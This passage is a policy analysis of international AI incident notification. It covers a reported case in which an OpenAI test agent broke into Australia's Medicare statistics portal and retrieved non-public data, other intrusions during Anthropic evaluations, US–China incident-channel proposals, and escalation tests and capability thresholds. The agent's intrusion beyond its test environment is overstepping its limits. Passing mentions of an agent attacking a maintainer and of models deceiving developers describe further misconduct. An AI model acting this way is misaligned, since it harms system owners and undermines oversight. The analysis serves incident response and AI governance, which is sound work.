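### How Australia found out

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

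This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, eastern Australian time. It was still June 18 in the United States, which probably explains why EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the earlier date. A report carried by ABC News gives July 18, which conflicts with the documents.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified Australia on September 10 by emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address the agency uses for security tips from the public. The email described the flaw and offered a briefing. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15.

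After the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Australia belongs to both the Network and the Five Eyes, but the warning came through a public inbox. A named contact at the AI institute, with instructions on whom to call, might have saved most of the nine days, but would not have shortened the 29 days or more between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

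Even then, ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He assumed that the agent had been studying medical spending for commercial reasons, but Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been running exercises to rate its models.

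Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way. Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. An inquiry will consider whether the company could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies did not detect the intrusion themselves. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might have been affected. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

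The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was not especially sensitive. The flaw was arguably the greater danger, because someone else could have found it while OpenAI was preparing its notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that reporting deadlines could be relaxed for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on limiting the damage. Relaxed deadlines may suit a full report to a regulator, but the owner of a vulnerable system needs to know at once. A two-sentence notice in mid-August would have been enough for Services Australia to close the portal.

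### The European Commission's inquiries

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The formal investigations reported by Bloomberg could open in December. These inquiries may produce more detail than the companies have published, but they come after the intrusions became public, so they cannot replace early notice.

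Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The argument has some force, because all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations it regularly runs before releasing a model, and OpenAI's prototype was never meant for the market.

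The argument is weaker once a test affects outsiders. The exemption makes sense for work that stays in a laboratory, but these models entered systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. The companies could reply that they never meant to test in real-world conditions. If the Commission accepted that, a developer might have no European duty to report an intrusion by an unreleased model, whether the cause was careless containment or bad luck.

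### How long notice took

The table gives the delays in days or months, as precisely as the published dates allow.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice to the victim | Discovery to notice to a government | Discovery to publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, January case | 6 to 8 months | Not stated | Not stated | 9 to 39 days |
| Anthropic, other three cases | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days for two victims | Not stated | 6 days |
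| OpenAI, Australian Medicare service | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 29 days (the victim was a government) | At least 43 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7 days after the attack ended | 1 day at most | Not stated; the victim had already told police | 1 day |
| AISI | 3 days after the first action | Within 7 days for GitHub | Same day | 7 days |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. Better monitoring might have shortened it, but a legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have. Such a deadline would have made a large difference in Australia. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Services Australia, longer than any first-report deadline in the EU Code or California's law, while Anthropic contacted its victims three days after it found the first intrusions. Both companies found the incidents by searching old records,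 so the search itself does not explain why OpenAI took longer.

The table does not reliably show which organisation is most careful. Each tester chose which dates to publish, and "discovery" might mean the first suspicious record or a finished review. OpenAI looks quick in the Hugging Face case partly because the victim had already detected and announced the attack. The table also omits any intrusion that nobody has found, so a company that never searches its records would have no delays to report.

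The testers' accounts barely mention other countries or how they learned of the events. OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic's July account and AISI's incident report describe contacts with victims, suppliers or outside investigators, but no warning to a foreign government. Australia received a direct message because it owned the system that the model had entered. A neighbouring country with a similar health portal would have had to learn of the intrusion from the news on September 24.

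## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, and each published one sentence about it. The channel may eventually give China a better way to receive warnings than Australia had when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal and the company sent its warning to a public inbox. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a definition of an incident, a deadline for notice or the name of an office that would respond.

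### From a 2024 proposal to an agreement

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI after Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on May 14, 2024, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report from CCTV News, China's state broadcaster.

Three weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline for emergencies involving civilian or military AI. Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, modeled the proposal on two Cold War agreements. The first created the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. The Soviet embassy in Washington had been giving its urgent messages to a telegraph runner. The second agreement, from 1971, covered notifying the other side of nuclear accidents and planned missile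 launches.

Ruhl suggested that an AI agreement could require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, by analogy with notice of missile launches. Notice of a training run would come before the model had harmed anyone, so it would be closer to a capability notification than anything the United States and China have agreed to since.

After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI, but the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths and does not mention AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of starting discussions, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly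 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency would take place in September.

On September 20, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Chinese state media mentioned only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". The next day, Bessent said on television that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The written agreement came at the end of that week, after Xi's visit to the White House.

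### What both governments have written

The White House published its text late on September 25, and China's foreign ministry published its own the next day. The American wording below is as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from the ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
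| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The differences are small, since "SI" is only the Trump administration's name for AI. In both versions, the governments intend to create the channel, and neither version obliges anyone to use it.

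The Chinese document adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the document does not link them.

### What officials have said since

On September 28, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, whether Beijing had accepted the American preference for an arrangement limited to safety and alerts. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that the UN should remain the main forum for governing AI, and that China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through the dialogue and other channels. China therefore seems to regard the arrangement with Washington as a supplement to its international plans.

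It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. In the CCTV report, broadcast in early October, former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said he understood that it had begun operating. Rudd heads the Asia Society, an American organisation with good contacts in both capitals, so he may know of arrangements that neither government has announced. But a week earlier, the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) had described the channel in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* as still a concept, with no Chinese agency named to run it.

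Bessent gave the fullest account in a speech on November 10. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and he said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the same speech in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), which mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

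Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations between the two countries. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump said some "joint guardrails" on AI were needed but gave no details. The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests how far apart the two leaders remained.

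The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent alone. He said on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. On November 28, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even if both governments put it in writing, it would govern how each country uses AI and would not cover when one should warn the other.

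The Shenzhen meeting seems to have produced no text on the incident channel. The next obvious occasion for one is in Miami, where the two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year. Ten weeks is not a long delay for this kind of work. The Washington–Moscow hotline took about two months to open, though the two governments had already signed a memorandum setting it up.

### What the public documents leave open

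The next table separates the two written texts from what officials have said or done.

| Question | Written texts | Officials' statements and actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as an incident? | No definition | Bessent has mentioned "serious incidents" and incidents that could affect national security |
| Who sends and receives notices? | No office named | Bessent and He have led the talks |
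| How fast must notice come? | No deadline | Bessent wants warnings to be prompt |
| What must the receiver do? | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Is a new capability covered if nothing has gone wrong? | The channel is for incidents; the dialogue is for "risks and benefits" | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |

The day after the White House published its text, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

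An incident in spring 2026 shows why the definition matters. Wang writes that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN reported the incident on September 18, two days before Bessent proposed the notification mechanism. Wang suspects a connection, but neither government has confirmed one.

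China would presumably want to hear about a mistake like this, because American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship. The United States might call it an internal intelligence error and keep quiet, since the troops never boarded and explaining the error would reveal something about its operations. According to Wang, the main disagreement is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China does not want the United States to set the standard alone.

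An equal standard could be awkward for Washington too. The best-known intrusions during AI tests in 2026 all involved American models, so under a strict rule the United States might have sent most of the notices in the first year.

The channel is even less likely to cover a new capability. OpenAI's August warning about Astra did not involve an incident, so there would have been nothing to report through the channel. Officials could have raised Astra in the dialogue if it had existed and met in time. A dialogue held every two months would have had slightly less than an even chance of meeting in the 27 days between OpenAI's warning and the model's release. China could read the warning online, but it could not have done so if OpenAI had told only the US government.

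### A voluntary channel for urgent notices

Researchers at IAPS, the think tank behind the American clearinghouse plan, have published two designs that would fill many of these gaps. The first is a channel that either government could use to notify the other of an urgent incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, 2026), published between the May and September summits, gives provisional recommendations for it.

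The design follows seven principles. Only the United States and China would belong to the channel, because they lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. It would carry only technical facts about incidents, and staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep it working. Using it would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. It would deal with dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft of a model by a third party, while attacks attributed to a state would be handled elsewhere. Both governments would formally recognise the channel and provide for its renewal. They would put civilian agencies in charge and could later expand its scope or admit other countries.

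Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a system's performance, do not count.

This definition sets a high threshold. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service would probably not have met it, even if the service had been Chinese, because it did not require a large-scale response. The cargo ship is harder to classify, since the chatbot's error put lives at risk but an analyst caught it in time. The definition also excludes dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet misused. A high threshold keeps trivial messages off an emergency line, but the line might then go unused for years, which is presumably why the design includes routine exchanges.

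Three tiers would govern when to use the channel and how it would operate at each tier. They draw on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because a report suggests a duty to a regulator.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with other countries, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's main AI regulator. The foreign ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise, so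 Elmgren and Koh also consider putting the regulator in charge.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that September's AI talks took place under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. After the May summit, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai had described this shift to the trade channel. They considered it practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable relationship, but they expected the talks to lean towards trade-related issues such as export controls.

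The trade teams may be well suited to negotiating a channel but not to running it. Negotiators who also discuss tariffs can easily use access to the channel as leverage, and Elmgren and Koh identify Chinese demands for concessions as a key American worry. The Treasury at least has some technical contacts through Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws.

CAISI also has less authority than the design assumes, because the NSA is responsible for judging models' hacking abilities. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and on September 8 it and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. A civilian office could still send the messages, but it would depend on an intelligence agency for the facts about some incidents.

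### A standing dialogue on risks and incidents

The second design focuses on the time between emergencies. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026) proposes a permanent body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, establish notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards.

Their model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese defence officials meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The officials can review a dangerous encounter between two ships, for example, and discuss how to avoid another. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both see some value in it.

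Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity, on both the military and civilian sides. The two countries would introduce it in phases. Adapted versions of existing defence channels would handle problems with military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that strays off course.

This design suits the cargo ship case better than the first one does. A review could have examined how a chatbot's error got as far as a boarding operation, without anyone having to decide in the middle of the night whether it was an "incident". The design also suits news of a new capability better, because the two countries can routinely share information about risks even when nothing has gone wrong.

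The designs are compatible, since the dialogue's third task is to set up notification procedures like those in the first design. But a body with military, civilian and industry subgroups would be much harder to keep narrow in scope. It would also take longer to set up than a list of telephone numbers, so it might make sense to begin with the list.

### How earlier lines worked in a crisis

The United States and China already have two publicly known crisis lines. Their leaders have had one since 1998, and their militaries have had the other, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Elmgren and Koh and Ruhl describe the lines' record as poor.

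| Year | Crisis | Use of the lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | American planes bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | American calls go unanswered |
| 2001 | An American and a Chinese military aircraft collide near Hainan Island | American calls go unanswered |
| 2020 | Chinese commanders fear a surprise American attack | The top US general reportedly reassures his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The defence line stays dormant, and China cancels several related military talks |
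| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | The defence line stays dormant |

The defence line is also slow, because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted five days, so a call requested at the start could have taken place during it. But the OpenAI agent was active in the Australian portal for only about an hour. If the portal had been Chinese, a call requested when the agent started would have taken place almost two days after it finished.

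The public record may make the hotlines look worse than they are. As Ruhl points out, most crisis communications are secret, and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without them. An unanswered call is also more likely to become public than a successful one. Still, each failure came when one government was publicly blaming the other, and Elmgren and Koh interpret the silence in 2022 as part of a wider signal of displeasure. A faster connection does not help if one side refuses to answer in order to send such a signal.

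### Whether a narrow civilian line would do better

In response to this record, Elmgren and Koh propose a channel with a narrow scope, civilian hosts and routine use. They consider military institutions especially sensitive to political shocks, but accept that no channel between the two countries is immune.

This is convincing for the problems of speed and expertise. Two technical offices that exchange messages every month will know whom to call and won't need 48 hours to arrange the call. Their staff could also tell a malfunctioning model from a deliberate attack more easily than a general or a diplomat could.

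Keeping a channel civilian, or narrow and regular, offers limited protection when a government refuses to talk. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended cooperation on climate change and drug control, which are civilian subjects. It also cancelled the maritime consultations, the model for the second IAPS design, even though they were narrow and regular. The two militaries resumed them in April 2024, so a routine can evidently survive a break, but the meetings would not have been available for an AI incident during those 20 months.

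The hardest case would resemble the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If an American company's AI agent accidentally damaged a Chinese ministry's computers, many people in Beijing would suspect a deliberate attack, and Chinese leaders might not want officials to be seen accepting an American explanation. A channel would be most useful in such a case, but Chinese officials would also be most likely to leave American messages unanswered.

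Elmgren and Koh put most of their hope in both sides fearing the same things, and there are some signs that they do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". The release of Mythos appears to have changed the Trump administration's view of frontier AI. The September talks also went ahead 12 days after the American accusations of copying, which China called groundless, though that quarrel was much milder than those of 1999 or 2022.

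Analysts disagree about how much trust a channel needs. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the two countries need only recognise that both are vulnerable. Sun expects that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, expects substance "only after mutual trust is built".

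Sun is probably right about setting up the channel, because exchanging telephone numbers and definitions requires little trust. Chen's point applies more to the messages sent through it. A message such as "our model has escaped its test environment and this is not an attack" is useful only if the recipient believes it. Routine use could also help here, because Chinese officials would have some reason to believe such a message if earlier, less important notices had turned out to be accurate.

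Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the channel an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but questions whether the two countries will use it effectively.

### The missing companies

Lim and Kok also consider it a weakness that the arrangement does not involve the companies that build the models. Harjani expects little change in the competition between them.

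The more immediate problem for notification is that a government can pass on only what it knows. If the portal that OpenAI's agent entered had belonged to a Chinese health agency, and OpenAI had told Washington and Beijing on the same day, 83 days after the intrusion, even a perfect channel between the two governments would not have saved any time.

China has the same problem. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American system, China's content rules might not require the developer to report it in time for the Chinese government to warn the US government.

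Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would start on the channel anyway, because it costs little and waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long, which seems right.

The second IAPS design would bring companies into the dialogue through its subgroups. At least one developer seems interested. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CCTV there had been discussions about something like a "red telephone" between the two countries. Industry members could quickly explain what a model had done and how to stop it. But they might say less about their own failures in front of a rival's government, so the most sensitive notices would probably still have to go through officials.

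Those officials would need to hear from the company first. If OpenAI had emailed only the Chinese agency, as it did the Australian one, the American officials would have had nothing to send through the channel.

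## A test for deciding when an AI event should be reported abroad

The United States and China have not said which AI incidents belong on their new channel. Any government that receives a report about an AI system must also decide whether anyone abroad needs to know. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose an eight-question test for this decision. They started with 27 candidate questions from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of fields such as health and finance, and kept those that bear on the decision, have some precedent, and can be answered with the little information available early on.

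The test has three possible results. "Escalate" means countries need to respond together, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international action is necessary.

### The eight questions

An official first asks whether an AI system was a cause of the event and records how certain the answer is. A doubtful case stays open while others look for evidence. The official then checks whether the event is in scope. The EU AI Act excludes purely military systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions because they want every severe event to be visible.

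The third question covers three situations that call for immediate escalation, even without known harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that would significantly increase the risk of misuse without its safeguards, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
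- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct a system or shut it down.

In these situations there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no organisation can see both the cause and the harm. For example, a company may know that its model weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them.

If none of the three applies, the official looks for related events. The official checks the past 30 days or so for events that share a technical cause, such as the same model, and the past 60 days for those that share a type of use or user. For similar behaviour in different companies' models, which takes longer to notice, the official checks the past 90 days. The official then judges the harm from related events as if they were a single event.

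Harm can fall into ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss, and harm to privacy and democratic norms. Each category has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Severe harm in any one category is enough to escalate the event.

Lesser harm may still qualify if it crosses borders. The official escalates if harm is confirmed in two countries, or if it is spreading abroad and another country must act to contain it. The seventh question is about permanent damage that has stopped spreading but affects other countries, such as the loss of medical records that hospitals in neighbouring countries also used.

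The last question is whether a near miss would have been severe and whether the same failure could happen to another developer or in another country. If both are true, the official sends an alert.

### Ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten cases, most of them from public incident databases.

| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
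| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualised images of people without consent, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign that uses AI-made news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation for AI developers to pick up as training data | Escalate |
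| Researchers get into an exposed database of AI agents' accounts in under three minutes | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unknown | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |

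The targeting case was probably the most severe of the ten, but they discarded it because it was military, although their own second question excludes nothing. Excluding military events matters for cases like the Chinese cargo ship that American troops nearly boarded because of a chatbot's error. That event could otherwise qualify for an alert as a near miss, but the exclusion would let the United States keep it to itself.

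The severity scale was also hard to use. It has no good measure of distress or loss of dignity. Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the Grok images reached "severe" when counted together, and two governments could easily disagree about this too. All ten results are the test designers' own judgements, so a trial by officials from several countries would be more informative.

### Two invented events

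Suppose someone steals a copy of the weights of the model that can switch off safety limits on industrial controllers. The developer discovers the theft but knows of no harm. Suppose also that another company's unreleased model passes that company's threshold for biological weapons in a trial where novices work on a harmless organism. Nobody has misused the model.

| Question | Stolen weights | Biological threshold passed |
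| --- | --- | --- |
| Was AI a cause? | Yes, if the official counts the harm the model could do | Nothing has happened yet, but suppose the official continues |
| Is it in scope? | Yes | Yes |
| Does an immediate trigger apply? | Yes, because the model is dangerous and the theft may not be contained | No, because the model has helped only testers, who were not making a weapon |
| Are there related events? | No need to ask | No |
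| Is there severe harm? | No need to ask | No |
| Is harm crossing borders? | No need to ask | No |
| Does permanent harm affect other countries? | No need to ask | No |
| Was there a near miss? | No need to ask | No, because nobody attempted an attack |
| **Result** | **Escalate** | **Discard** |

The theft correctly leads to escalation at the third question. But an official who reads the first question strictly might stop there, because a thief caused the event and the AI was only the thing stolen. The first question needs rewording to prevent this. The containment condition will rarely stop an escalation, because a company can hardly ever prove that no other copy exists.

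The official must also know that the stolen model is dangerous. If the developer had never tested it on controllers, the theft might look like an ordinary commercial crime. Even a good incident test therefore depends on earlier work to find out what models can do.

The biological result would not meet the test. The flowchart starts with "Incident detected", so an official might not even open it. The near-miss question mentions hazards in its title but covers only a "closely averted incident". OpenAI's August 7 warning about Astra would not meet the test either, for the same reason. Other governments would hear about the biological model only after it had given someone real help with a weapon, or after a theft or loss of control.

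Gomez and colleagues' own reasoning supports a wider test. They argue that for these weapons, a model's capability justifies escalation before anyone confirms harm, because AI's part in an attack is hard to establish afterwards. It would be enough to add the question "Has a test shown that a model can give expert-level help with such a weapon?" A yes should probably lead only to an alert, since there is nothing yet for countries to contain together.

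### Where European and Californian law would miss events

Gomez and colleagues also compared their questions with the EU AI Act and SB 53, and found three weaknesses.

In most cases, both laws require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer rarely sees what happens outside its own systems, so it may have nothing to report until it is too late to intervene. Exceptions include California's clause on models that deceive their developers and the EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights.

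The laws also focus on single events. If a model helped with a dozen small break-ins in a month, each might be too minor to report, but together they could reveal an ability that the developer's tests had missed. EU rules already require financial firms to combine related computer failures over six months. Doing the same across AI companies would require a central office with access to their records, and even that might not be enough. Investigators linked the Russian influence campaigns months or years after some of the events, long after a 90-day window would have closed, and most left no useful trace in any developer's systems.

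Finally, some legal definitions are too hard to apply quickly. One type of serious incident under the AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply this definition, a company would have to know which obligations count, what infringes each one, and how an infringement would appear in its data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest rehearsing each kind of incident to learn who could observe what, and when.

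### Why capability thresholds differ

An extra question about capability would need an agreed threshold, or each country would answer it differently. Incident reports could help set one. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes monitoring as a source of evidence for identifying and refining "red lines", the limits of acceptable risk. For now, companies mostly set their own thresholds.

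*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares how three companies word their thresholds. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds enough expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a possible threshold but dropped the category in February 2026.

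That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, but it restricted the model's release anyway. A government that relied on notices of threshold crossings would have heard about GPT-5.5 but not about Mythos Preview, the stronger model.

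Companies also have commercial reasons to differ. A vague or high threshold lets a company release sooner while still claiming to honour its safety commitments, and competitors then feel pressure to loosen theirs.

Governments also use different criteria for risk. California defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the dollar value of damage, while the AI Act often uses only the word "serious". Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The same paper warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

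### What a common threshold would have to specify

The proposed minimum for cyber in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* fixes the whole test as well as the wording.

| Part | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Complete the 32-step network attack |
| Tools | The same software setup for every model |
| Effort allowed | 100 million tokens |
| Number of attempts | Chosen before testing starts |
| Pass mark | A success rate distinguishable from zero |

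The limit on effort matters because a model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

The pass mark allows one lucky run to decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. Testers must calculate a range for the model's true success rate and check that the bottom of the range is above zero. For 2 successes in 10, the range is about 3% to 56%. But with the paper's method, even 1 success in 10 gives a lower limit of about 0.25%, so the rule only requires at least one success. Raising the required lower limit to, say, 2% would require two successes in ten.

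Biology is harder, even though the three companies have similar lower thresholds, which are roughly about helping people with limited skills or resources cause serious harm. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold. In its trials, people using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written protocol as people without it, just short of the 2.0 that Anthropic had set as a signal. With so few participants, the difference between 1.97 and 2.0 could easily be chance, yet a rule that applied the 2.0 cutoff strictly would have required no notice.

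An attacker must also succeed at every stage of making and using a weapon, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose planning succeeds 80% of the time and preparing the biological agent for use succeeds 1% of the time, for a combined chance of 0.8%. A model that makes planning certain to succeed raises the combined chance only to 1%, while one that raises the chance of successful preparation to 10% raises it to 8%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore recommends that a biological threshold depend on the physical and practical stages, but reports that no accepted test covers the whole chain.

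A shared biological test would also have to define the imagined attacker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes standard attacker profiles with fixed resources. It cites an earlier review in which no company's model report met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests.

The proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This threshold is compatible with all three companies' wording, but it would be a poor trigger for notification because the warning would come after three months of very fast progress.

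Outside testers could already apply the cyber threshold if they had access to the models, but no authority can impose it on every company.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A low pass mark produces notices about weak models that succeeded by chance, while a high one misses dangerous models. Suppose institutes test 100 models a year on the network attack, with ten attempts each. Ninety are weak and succeed in 5% of attempts on average, and ten are dangerous and succeed in 30%. A weak model has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95^10), so if one success is enough for a notice, about 40% of the weak models, or 36, will cause a false alarm.

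| Successes needed in 10 attempts | False alarms a year | Dangerous models missed a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.8 |

The best pass mark depends on how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. With these numbers, two successes is best if a miss is between about 3 and 23 times as bad, and one is better above that. A missed warning about biological weapons could well be more than 23 times as bad, which is a reason to set a low pass mark there.

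But with a pass mark of one success, 36 of the roughly 46 notices each year would be false, and foreign officials might stop reading them. Increasing the number of attempts to 40, with a pass mark of six, would produce about one false alarm a year and miss about one model a decade, but it would take four times as much computing.

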